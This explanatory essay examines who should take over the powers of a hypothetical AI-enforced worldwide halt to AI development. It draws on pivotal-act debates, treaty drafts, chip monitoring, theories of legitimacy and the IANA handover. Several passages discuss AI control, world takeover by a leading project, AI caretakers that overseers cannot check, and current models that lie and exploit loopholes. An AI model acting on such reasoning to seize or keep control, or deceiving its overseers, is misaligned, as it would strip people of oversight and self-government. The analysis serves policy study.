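# Choosing Who Receives Power After an AI-Enforced Halt to AI Development

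## What an AI-enforced halt is and why someone must receive its powers

An AI-enforced halt is a worldwide stop to the development of more dangerous artificial intelligence, in which a powerful AI system does much of the work of detecting and stopping violations. The idea comes from a small literature on how humanity might survive the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No such halt has happened. The existing proposals, thought experiments and draft treaties mostly deal more with starting a halt than with who should run it ten years later.

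The enforcement system is the AI system that polices the halt, along with its hardware, access keys and data. The holder is the company, state or coalition that initially controls this system. If the holder gives up its powers, some institution has to take them over. That institution is the recipient, and the transfer is the handover.

### Why some researchers want a halt

The main worry is misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals that its makers did not intend. Developers create a modern AI model by running an automated training process that sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, and nobody can reliably read a goal off those weights or put one in by hand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore argue, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that companies are not on track to solve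 the problem before someone builds superintelligence, and that a misaligned superintelligence would plausibly cause human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about misalignment. Their evidence includes current models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. This is good evidence that present training methods are unreliable, but the further step to extinction is an argument about systems nobody has built yet.

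Many people outside MIRI take the risk seriously. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. These numbers are personal judgments that nobody has a method for checking.

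The halt has to be worldwide because a partial one would only change who develops advanced AI first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

Someone can think the risk is high and still oppose a halt, as Amodei does. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers can solve alignment while they continue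 developing AI.

### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, uses "pivotal act" to mean an action that changes the situation so much that humanity has either won or has a drastically better chance of winning. He deliberately set the bar high so that people could not apply the term to work that merely helps. A useful paper on AI safety is not a pivotal act, because the AI race continues as before.

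Yudkowsky's stock example is burning all the GPUs, the specialised chips on which companies train AI. He offers it mainly to show how drastic a sufficient action would be. He argues that people would need advanced AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, because otherwise they could already do it, and they can't. The system would have to do things they could not work out for themselves, so it would be too powerful for weakness to make it safe. He concludes, "There are no pivotal weak acts."

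The term does not strictly require a coup. The forum post *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are* notes that founding a global institution that could regulate AI effectively would also count. But the post acknowledges that preventing a misaligned system from arising anywhere takes a great deal of control over the world, however one gets it.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) accepts that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to relying on one actor for all of it. He proposes instead a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring about the same result piece by piece. His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to physically shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one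 institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part.

Critch argues against unilateral pivotal acts because of the harm that planning one causes. A laboratory that plans to burn its rivals' chips frightens those rivals into rushing to carry out a pivotal act of their own. It also has to hire people who are willing to break property law and cross borders by force, and its chief executive might wonder when they will turn on the company. Defenders of the unilateral route reply that one determined actor is far more likely to succeed than all the major governments acting together. They note that governments have not managed a worldwide ban even on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Critch claims only that a distributed process is safer and more practical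 to attempt, not that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky's reply to the immune system is the part that matters most for the handover. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, what they would do to countries that refused, and who would control the drones. Critch had openly left such details aside. But the questions apply to any halt, including one that a hundred parties build together. Spreading the work over many parties changes who holds the power and may make them much less frightening, but someone still has to operate the system.

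### Three ways a halt could arise

In the simplest story, a single company builds a system far ahead of its rivals and uses it to disable their projects. The company would then formally hold the power, but in practice a few people might. Scher and colleagues estimate that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten individuals would control the first superintelligence. Whether so few people are entitled to decide for everyone is a separate question from whether they could keep control. The research organisation Forethought doubts that they could. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a private company as the least likely of the possible builders to end up ruling, because the company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can seize it or threaten to. Control of a halt begun by a company may therefore pass quickly to a state. That first transfer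 would happen under duress, before anyone had deliberated about who should receive the power.

A state could also act alone, with a system it had built or taken over. No authority stands above a state, so the only outside checks are other states. They could demand a copy of the model's weights and threaten war, or threaten to withhold components that chip factories need, if the state refused. If the threat worked, several states would hold the system instead of one. Otherwise, a single government would hold it, and much would depend on who controlled that government.

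The remaining route is a treaty. A coalition of states agrees to limit the training of new models, tracks specialised chips, and uses AI to help inspectors check that members comply. MIRI's draft agreement and AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy proposal, both roughly follow this route, though *AI 2040* aims for slow, monitored development rather than an indefinite stop. The powers go to a council set up by the treaty, which exists before the enforcement system and starts with written rules. The AI can also be much weaker than in the other two routes, because inspectors, sanctions and the ordinary power of states do most of the enforcement.

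A coalition would not necessarily be a safer holder of these powers than a single country. Forethought points out that a consortium of governments would be harder for outsiders to restrain, because it would command more force, might contain the entire chip supply chain, and would face fewer outside adversaries. Its members would therefore have to restrain one another.

### Why the holder's power outlasts the emergency

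One reason someone must receive the system's powers is that a halt has to be maintained. A reader of the forum post on pivotal acts pointed out that melting the world's GPUs once and then shutting down would achieve little, because people would make more. The system has to keep melting GPUs, or keep deterring people from building them, until something better is in place. It also has to survive angry governments' attempts to turn it off, unless those governments have agreed to the halt.

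Maintaining a halt probably gets harder with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 after five years, and inspectors would have to monitor office basements as well as giant data centres. A ban on the relevant research could slow the trend, but someone would have to enforce that ban too.

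Forethought offers the other reason, which concerns how general the holder's power is. Its argument is about the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across cognitive work), and it goes in steps:

1. Suppose developers can align AI at all. The first project must then decide whose instructions its AGI will follow. The obvious choice is to give the project's own governing board the last word, including on any later change to the rules. The project then controls its AGI and the systems which that AGI goes on to build.
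2. Suppose also that there is a large intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and AGI soon leads to superintelligence. The project gains so large an advantage that, unless others check it quickly, it could dominate the world. It might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.
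3. At that point the project decides what happens next. It could give power back, but nobody could make it do so. It has become a de facto world government without necessarily having set out to be one.

How far this goes depends on three properties of the explosion. It has to be fast, so that the leader pulls away before others react; sustained, so that progress continues long enough to produce an overwhelming advantage; and concentrated, so that the project doesn't rely on outside suppliers or partners who could refuse to cooperate. Forethought says nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion would have these properties, and that present evidence cannot rule them out. It presents the note as work in progress on a line of research it does not plan to continue, so the argument should be treated as a serious possibility and no more.

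Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the gain to AI itself, as ABC News reported, which suggests that progress could be fast. But Amodei puts the usual gap between the leading American companies at a few months or less, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than a year, so any one project would be unlikely to stay alone in front for long. AI Futures Project also expects the winner's lead to be short, but warns that a tiny group could still control the world's only superintelligences for some months. These views are compatible because a three-month lead matters little while progress is slow but a great deal if AI can do a decade of research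 in that time.

A halt changes this calculation in two ways that Forethought does not discuss, and the result depends largely on whether the halt also binds the holder. Rivals catching up is one of the main ways a leader would lose power, and a halt is meant to prevent that. A holder that stops everyone else therefore makes its own lead permanent, however small. But a holder that also stops its own research gives up the sustained progress on which Forethought's argument relies, and may be left with a system that is good at policing chips but not much use for running the world.

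Either way, a holder that wants to end its own rule without ending the halt needs someone to take over. Forethought mentions releasing the models openly as one way to give power back, but after a halt that would give everyone access to the dangerous system. Switching off the enforcement system would let the race resume. The recipient also inherits the decision to end the halt, because a halt that nobody could end would deny humanity the benefits of safe AI even after people had learned how to build it.

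### The four candidate recipients

The holder could return its powers to national governments, each of which would police AI in its own territory. It could hand them to the United Nations, which already includes nearly every state. States could found a new multinational body for the purpose, with its own membership, voting rules and staff. Or the holder could submit to a global constituent assembly. People around the world would choose this assembly to write a constitution, and it would normally not govern under that constitution afterwards.

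### How far the world is from a halt in December 2026

Nobody has built an enforcement system, and no government has agreed to a halt. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Detailed treaty plans exist, but Scher and colleagues say the political will to adopt theirs is lacking.

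The closest thing to a pause is a small, voluntary delay by one company, which can end it at any time. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and that Amodei wants legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself.

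In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House named it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese government's version uses just "AI". As of 17 November the next round had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Such a channel lets the governments warn each other but gives neither the power to stop anything, so for now any study of how a handover might go has to rely on proposals, formal models and past transfers of power.

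## Listing the powers to hand over and setting the tests for a recipient

The holder of an AI-enforced halt has several powers that require very different abilities. An institution that is good at counting chips may be a poor judge of when humanity is ready for superintelligence. Most of the powers below appear in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, in which a council and a technical body run the halt. That draft relies on inspectors and national governments, so an AI-enforced halt adds the power to control the enforcement system.

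### The seven powers and what each requires

| Power | Skills | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and tracking AI chips | Intelligence analysis, customs work, accounting | Chip factories, sales and electricity records, satellite images | To make owners declare chips and to approve transfers |
| Inspecting how chips are used | Hardware engineering, computer security | Data centres, including private and military ones | To enter sites and have chips switched off |
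| Setting and changing limits | AI research, forecasting | Test results from permitted models | To make binding rules quickly, including rules on research |
| Licensing permitted work | Reading training code, judging individual projects | Companies' code and training data | To approve, refuse or pause a project |
| Punishing or stopping violators | Law, diplomacy, cyber and military planning | Evidence that will persuade other states | To impose sanctions and, at the extreme, use force |
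| Holding the enforcement system | Running and correcting a very capable AI | Its weights, keys and hardware | To instruct it, change it and shut it down |
| Deciding when the halt ends | Alignment science, political judgement | Evidence from all the other work | To lift the limits for everyone |

New chips are easier to track than chips people have already bought. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the chips. Inspectors at those few sites could follow each new chip to its data centre. For existing chips, the paper uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further searching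 would probably still leave about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But 100 such chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and a recipient would need sales records, informers and police searches to find a site that small. States can use these methods at home, but international bodies rarely have the power to.

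Inspecting known chips is simpler. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), physical inspections are feasible now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that most other methods need years of research, though physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. One method they like is to restrict the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips, so that the chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. If inspectors can't get enough assurance any other way, the draft agreement requires owners to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

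The limits will need frequent revision. Proposed thresholds for a ban on training already range from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations. The estimate of a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms may also be too low. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates as high as 60-fold, so a limit fixed in a treaty could be out of date within months. Controlling computation is also not enough, because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes, AI would keep improving through better data and algorithms. The recipient therefore needs some authority over what scientists may study, a much more sensitive power to give an international body than counting chips.

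Licensing lets a halt leave room for useful AI, such as medical tools and self-driving cars. The licensing staff see companies' code and data, and their decisions are worth a lot of money to the applicants. What needs a license depends on how advanced AI already is. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes restrictions on training, on later modification of a trained model, and on inference, which means running the model. If dangerous systems already exist, restrictions on inference matter most. An AI-enforced halt probably begins with such systems in existence, because the enforcement system may itself be dangerous to copy or modify.

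The power to stop violators ranges from extra monitoring and sanctions to sabotage, chip seizures and air strikes. Under the draft agreement, member states use the force and the council reviews what they did. A recipient with a capable enforcement system might be able to disable a country's data centres without asking any member for troops, which would make it unlike existing international agencies.

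The enforcement system is also the hardest thing to hand over completely. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of leading open models take up about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to someone else that every copy has been deleted. So a holder could transfer the system and secretly keep a copy.

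Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus on methods that would work for superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to proceed with. Deciding whether these conditions are met will take a good deal of judgement, and the people deciding will have interests of their own. Companies and states that expect to win the next race will want the halt to end early, while its staff may lose their jobs when it ends. Anyone who can raise the training limits far enough can end the halt without announcing it, so the power to loosen limits needs the same safeguards as the power to end the halt.

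### Legitimacy

Four tests apply to any recipient of these powers. Legitimacy is the right to hold them. Competence is the ability to do the work. Resistance to capture is the ability to stop any one state, company or faction from using the institution for its own ends. Persistence is the ability to keep dangerous development stopped until the recipient deliberately ends the halt.

Legitimacy is the hardest of these to define. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. They distinguish having the right to rule from being widely believed to have it, and their standard concerns the right itself.

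Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that an institution is legitimate simply because states consented to it. Many governments are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights, so they have no legitimacy to pass on. They argue that requiring every state's consent, even to protect weak states, gives tyrannies a veto, and that weak states have more to fear from strong states acting outside institutions than inside them. Consent from democracies counts for more but still isn't enough. A poor democracy can't really refuse to join a body that controls access to world trade, and the same would be true of one that controlled access to AI chips. Democracies also tend to neglect the interests of foreigners.

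They reject one person, one vote as a requirement too, mainly because the world has no political structure through which everyone could control such a body, and no global public that regularly debates common problems. Elections would also fail to protect minorities without a free press and checks on officials.

Their alternative, which they call the Complex Standard, has three parts:

1. Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent.
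2. The institution does not persistently violate basic human rights, provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and keeps to its own procedures and goals.
3. It provides usable information and public reasons for its decisions, so that outsiders can challenge both its performance and its goals.

Buchanan and Keohane treat the conditions in the second part as matters of degree. The more of them an institution meets, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. An institution might even fail one or two and remain legitimate if the alternative were grim enough and the institution had the means and the will to improve. For a halt this exception is dangerously broad, since any recipient could say that the alternative to its rule is extinction. A recipient that relies on the exception should at least have to publish what it will fix and by when.

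The standard fits a halt imperfectly in two other ways. It was written for institutions that generally don't use coercion, so it is better treated as a minimum for a recipient that can disable computers in any country. It also holds that the consent of undemocratic states adds no legitimacy. Those states include China, and a worldwide halt could hardly work without China. China's agreement therefore matters a great deal for persistence but, by this standard, very little for legitimacy.

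A holder might also impose a recipient on a world that had little choice. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are undemocratic and did not arise from free and fair agreement. If so, an imposed recipient could start with a weak claim to legitimacy and strengthen it through the good it does.

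The most practical sign of an institution's legitimacy is how it responds to questions. Outsiders often can't tell whether it is breaking its own rules, but they can tell when it refuses to answer. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. The test is harder to apply to a body enforcing a halt, because its inspectors have good reasons to keep some methods and research secret. But the body can still publish its reasons for each punishment, the number of inspections each state has refused, and its responses to critics. The draft agreement also requires any state that uses force to announce its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

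### Signs of competence, capture and persistence

Competence is the easiest quality to test. One can compare the chips an institution has located with factory records, find out how small a hidden cluster its inspectors can detect, and time how long they take to reach a suspect site. The draft agreement calls for access within 24 hours. A more basic test is whether anyone has been given the job of detecting breaches. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 127 records of prohibitions on AI, and 56% do not specify who would detect a breach. Only nine of the bodies it covers are dedicated AI regulators, and none of them, including the EU's AI Office, has a stated duty to monitor a prohibition. Having a ban in law is therefore weak evidence that a government could enforce one.

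The test for capture covers who appoints and dismisses the head, who pays, where the hardware sits, and whether a member can block an inspection of its own territory. The draft agreement does poorly on this test. The United States and China would at first be the only council members, and they would fund the budget and choose the head. Surprise inspections would need both countries' consent, so either could block one on its own territory. Each would also run its own verification, which would protect them from each other but do much less to protect everyone else. Unequal treatment of similar cases is another sign of capture, as when the International Monetary Fund went easier on borrowers with powerful patrons in the 1990s.

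Control of a very capable AI makes capture harder to see. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that separate checks on an AI authority start to fail together when it is far more capable than its overseers, because every check depends on the overseers understanding what the AI does. A court, an auditor and a council are not independent safeguards if they all rely on the AI's explanations. A useful sign is whether staff can confirm a reported violation with evidence that did not come from the AI.

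Barnett lists ways that governments could lose control of AI, which can be used as signs in judging persistence. They include growing numbers of untracked chips, training spread across many small sites, researchers moving to states that refuse inspection, and violations that go unpunished. He thinks governments can reverse refusals and weak deterrence, but that algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. Signs of these almost irreversible changes should therefore count for more, especially since he sees no clear marker for when it is too late. A promise in the charter is weak evidence of persistence. For example, the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

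### Why each test needs a minimum score

Setting a minimum score for each of the four tests is better than adding up the scores, because strength on one test doesn't make up for weakness on another. Suppose one candidate gets 9 out of 10 for legitimacy, competence and resistance to capture but 1 for persistence, and another gets 6 on everything. The first has the higher total, 28 to 24, but if its halt collapses and someone builds a misaligned superintelligence, its fair procedures won't matter. High persistence can also make a weakness worse, since a captured institution that lasts for a century is worse than one that lasts for ten years. A minimum of 5 on each test would rule out the first candidate and keep the second.

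Rost uses a similar rule for proposals to give an AI a governing role, and rejects a proposal that fails on any one of his six dimensions. He concedes that existing institutions don't satisfy all six perfectly, and the main objection to high minimums is that they may rule out everybody. Rejecting every candidate leaves the current holder in charge, and the holder may do worse than any of them, so the holder should face the same tests. If nobody passes, the options are to repair the best candidate, give it fewer powers, or accept a temporary arrangement. It makes sense to set the minimums so that they exclude only unacceptable failures, then compare the remaining candidates by how well they do, as Buchanan and Keohane do.

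### The odds of a halt lasting twenty years

Small yearly risks of collapse add up quickly over the life of a halt. If a halt has the same chance *p* of collapsing in each year it reaches, the chance that it lasts *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 61% |
| 3% | 54% | 22% |
| 5% | 36% | 8% |

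These rates are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The risk is also unlikely to stay constant. If it began at 1% and rose by a quarter of a percentage point each year as algorithms improved, the chance of lasting twenty years would be about 50%.

A good record doesn't prove that an institution is safe either. An institution with a 5% yearly risk of collapse still has a 60% chance of surviving its first ten years, so a decade without a collapse would barely distinguish it from a much safer one. The warning signs therefore matter more than the absence of a collapse so far.

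The same arithmetic applies to the danger of the handover itself. Suppose the holder's yearly risk is 3% and a recipient's would be 1%. Even if the transfer carried a one-off 10% risk of collapse, it would raise the chance of lasting twenty years from 54% to 74%. On persistence alone, the transfer would be worth making unless its own risk exceeded about a third. If the recipient were no safer than the holder, any risk in the transfer would only lower the chance of lasting, and the case for a handover would have to rest on legitimacy or resistance to capture.

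## Who is entitled to choose the recipient

A holder that picks its own replacement is using the power it means to give up. Nobody has authorised it to decide who will police AI for the next few decades, and that decision may be the most consequential thing it ever does with the power. A vote is the obvious remedy, but someone must first decide who can vote and what the question is.

### The boundary problem

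In 1956 the British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings criticized President Woodrow Wilson's doctrine of self-determination, under which peoples choose their own governments. He argued that letting the people decide seemed reasonable but was "in fact ridiculous", because somebody must first decide who the people are (quoted in Anthony Whelan, *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement*). Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that it threatens an infinite regress, because choosing the voters democratically would need an earlier vote, which would need voters of its own, and so on.

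The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democracy cannot settle who belongs to the group that decides, because it is a way for an existing group to make decisions. Arrhenius (2004) replies in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that democracy can also be an ideal, under which people whom a decision relevantly affects ought to have some influence over it. He imagines the United States holding a referendum on where to test a nuclear bomb, in which Americans choose a site near the border because the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico. This vote would be democratic if only citizens were entitled to a say.

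Robert Goodin worked out this "all affected interests" principle most fully. He argued that people unaffected by a decision might have been affected if it had gone the other way, and that the choice of what to vote on affects people too. Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, quotes his 2007 conclusion that virtually everyone in the world, and "everyone in all possible future worlds", should be entitled to vote on any proposal.

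The main rival is the "all subjected" principle, which gives a vote to the people whom a body can bind with its rules. Miller generally prefers it, because having an interest in a decision often entitles a person only to fair consideration. Job applicants have a lot at stake in an appointment, but that doesn't entitle them to a seat on the selection committee. Enforced rules, by contrast, expose people to domination, and a vote gives them some protection. But this principle may not keep the electorate small either. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), points out that states now criminalise some acts, such as planning terrorism, wherever people commit them. Miller doubts that most people, who will never encounter such a law, are really subject to it.

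This disagreement hardly matters for a halt, because both principles imply an electorate of all humanity. An enforcement system that can disable a computer in any country subjects everyone to whoever runs it, and the danger it guards against affects everyone. The harder question is what that electorate should decide. Miller argues that the boundary problem also covers which issues voters decide. The same voters could choose only who runs the inspections, or they could also choose when the halt ends.

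An entitlement to a say doesn't guarantee that a worldwide vote would work. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) argues that no single principle settles who should decide. She thinks people should ask which arrangement best serves the values at stake in the circumstances, and notes that democracy can fail in societies with deep divisions and little trust. The world as a whole largely fits that description. Theuns adds that the citizens of a global democracy could not learn enough about their government to hold it to account. His objection is much stronger against a permanent world government than against one vote on who should run a halt.

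### Five ways for a holder to choose

**Choosing alone** is fast and lets the holder consider secrets about the enforcement system that it couldn't safely share with voters. It is also the procedure most open to favouritism, since a company might choose its home government or a government might choose its allies. The recipient would owe its position to the holder, which could be keeping a secret copy of the system.

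**Restoring what existed before** resembles what Miller calls the conservative reply to the boundary problem, which is to keep the states that already exist because any way of dividing people up is partly arbitrary. Restoration would not fully spare the holder from choosing. The holder can return whatever it seized, such as data centres, but the power to stop AI development worldwide has no previous owner, because nobody had it before the halt. Going back entirely to the old arrangement would also bring back the race that led to the halt.

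**Publishing the choice before the halt begins** lets outsiders object while they still have some leverage. It might also calm rivals, who have reason to fear whoever will rule afterwards. But a company that names a recipient also reveals its plan to halt everyone else, so Critch's warning about frightening rivals into a race applies in full. A treaty coalition doesn't have this problem, because its plans are public anyway. In either case, little can make a holder keep its promise once it is stronger than everyone who might enforce it. The promised recipient may also have changed by then. Publishing criteria instead of a name avoids being tied to a recipient who has changed, though the holder then judges who meets the criteria.

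**Consulting states** brings in the governments whose police and customs officers a halt needs, and Buchanan and Keohane's standard for legitimacy includes the consent of rights-respecting democracies. There is also a historical argument for it. *Global democracy* (Goodin, 2010) notes that countries democratised by first limiting the ruler and making him answer to a few people. That circle tended to widen, and a wide franchise came very late. Global democracy could therefore begin without one vote per person, which is what people who dismiss it as unrealistic usually picture. But Goodin later cautioned that in nineteenth-century Britain, the middle classes won the vote and then were in no hurry to extend it.

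States are also candidates to receive the powers, individually or through the United Nations. The logic of Miller's selection committee therefore implies that they should be heard but shouldn't make the appointment. Preventing them from making the choice would be hard, because a recipient that the major states reject would struggle to enforce anything.

**A worldwide vote** fits the theory best. It would be slow, though, and governments that rig their own elections would count many of the ballots. And the organisers keep a good deal of power even if every ballot is honest. Suppose three equal blocs of voters rank the options like this:

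| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | National governments | United Nations | New body |
| B | United Nations | New body | National governments |
| C | New body | National governments | United Nations |

In head-to-head votes, governments beat the United Nations, the United Nations beats the new body, and the new body beats governments, each time by two blocs to one. If the organisers run two rounds, whichever option they hold back for the second round wins. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. Real opinion might not form such a cycle, but a holder that sets the question and the order of voting may still be choosing the recipient.

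The holder keeps some control over the choice under all of these procedures. It helps to combine them, for example by publishing criteria early and letting others draft the plan, and to let people undo the choice later.

### The dispute between Critch and Soares

AI researchers have mostly argued about an earlier question, whether one institution should ever put itself in the position of acting for everyone. Critch objects to plans of that kind. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as a dangerous system escaping onto the internet, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to use them. In his view, the usual argument wrongly infers "the leading laboratory must" from "someone must stop the dangerous projects". A laboratory will probably have AI with alarming abilities well before it has one that could disable its rivals, and it can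 show those abilities to influential outsiders who then help to regulate. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes a shared route, in which the parties would settle who runs the halt while they were building it.

Events since then give Critch's hope only modest support. AI abilities have become very alarming to many people, and governments have responded with talks and an incident channel, but they have not agreed to halt AI development.

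Nate Soares of MIRI starts from the same moral worry. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but he doesn't see one and expects design by committee to go badly, so he thinks whoever is in a position to prevent the catastrophe will have to do it. But he says this group must not then decide how the future goes. He thinks it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to fix their morals in place forever, and that the same is true of any society today. In his view, the group should end the immediate danger, which would also remove the time pressure, and then leave the lasting questions to a process that allows for moral progress. For the same reason, he opposes rushing into a binding vote of all humanity on the whole future.

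Soares is optimistic that such a group would give up control. He says that anyone who solves alignment in time will have shown unusual competence and sanity, and that the serious researchers he knows want to avoid imposing their own values. This is weak evidence, because people who don't yet hold power find it easy to say they would give it up, and technical skill is little indication of restraint. The eventual holder may also be a government that has taken the system from the researchers. One reader raised a different problem, that a future left open could include torture. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering may not see leaving it open as neutral.

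Much of the disagreement is about whether enough institutions will act in time. If they will, Critch's route avoids creating a lone holder. Otherwise the case for Soares's route is much stronger, but he leaves open who would run the halt while humanity deliberates. That caretaker will gain staff and allies who want it to stay. A holder that postpones choosing the lasting recipient still has to choose a caretaker right away, even if it appoints itself.

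An August 2026 essay on "civilisational handoff", meaning people putting AIs in charge of important decisions, suggests how to limit that caretaker when it is an AI rather than an institution. The author wants the AIs to have minimal goals: ending the period of acute danger, preventing illegitimate concentrations of power, and protecting human deliberation from manipulation. Their means should also be conservative, which includes staying near human intelligence, avoiding wild economic growth, and asking actual people about their values instead of simulating them. The reasoning is that AIs may be trustworthy in familiar conditions but not in strange ones. More ambitious projects should wait until the AIs understand human values better, which may take more intelligence and technology than these limits allow.

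Much of this also applies to a human caretaker, which would be new and untested too. The goal of preventing illegitimate concentrations of power carries over badly, because somebody has to judge what is illegitimate, and a caretaker with that authority could use it against any rival to its rule. Its mandate should probably cover only dangerous AI development.

The author also thinks AIs might hand decisions back, and so advises people not to dismantle their institutions. A reader replied that institutions can continue to exist formally but lose the ability to do their work, because reviewing someone else's decisions is poor practice for making them. This limits how long Soares's approach can work, because if a caretaker's AI runs the halt for twenty years, there may be no competent recipient left to choose.

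### How the United States gave up the internet's naming functions

In one well-documented case, a government gave up a worldwide function through a published procedure. Because the internet grew out of a US military network, the US government supervised the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions. These are keeping the registry of technical codes, allocating number addresses, and managing the root zone file, which is the master list of top-level domains such as .com. The file is part of the domain name system, which matches names to the numbers that computers use. ICANN, a California non-profit, did the work under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department.

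NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) calls the US government's role "limited and clerical". Officials checked that ICANN had followed its procedures, then authorised Verisign to change the root zone file. They never refused a request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, although internet users saw the government's contract with ICANN as a backstop in case ICANN became insolvent or fell under one group's control.

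The government had described its role as temporary since 1998. In October 2013 the organisations that run the internet's technical infrastructure called for a faster transfer, and on 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up the role. It asked ICANN to convene the interested parties and draw up a plan. The plan needed broad community support and had to meet four conditions:

- support the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments make policy together
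- keep the naming system secure, stable and resilient
- meet the needs of the customers and partners who rely on the IANA services
- keep the internet open

NTIA also ruled out any plan that would replace it with a government or an intergovernmental organisation. It named the convenor and the parties the convenor should work with, and so largely decided on its own who counted as the community. That decision resolved the boundary problem and allowed the process to begin.

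A coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities issued a call for proposals on 8 September 2014, with a deadline of 15 January 2015. The users of each of the three functions wrote a proposal for it. The groups for numbers and technical codes finished on time, but the naming group finished late because ICANN did the naming work itself and the members had to decide whether a new outside body should oversee it. Under their compromise, ICANN took over the government's supervisory role, and a new ICANN affiliate does the work under contract. The plan also gave the users a way to replace the operator and gave ICANN's member communities seven powers to check its board.

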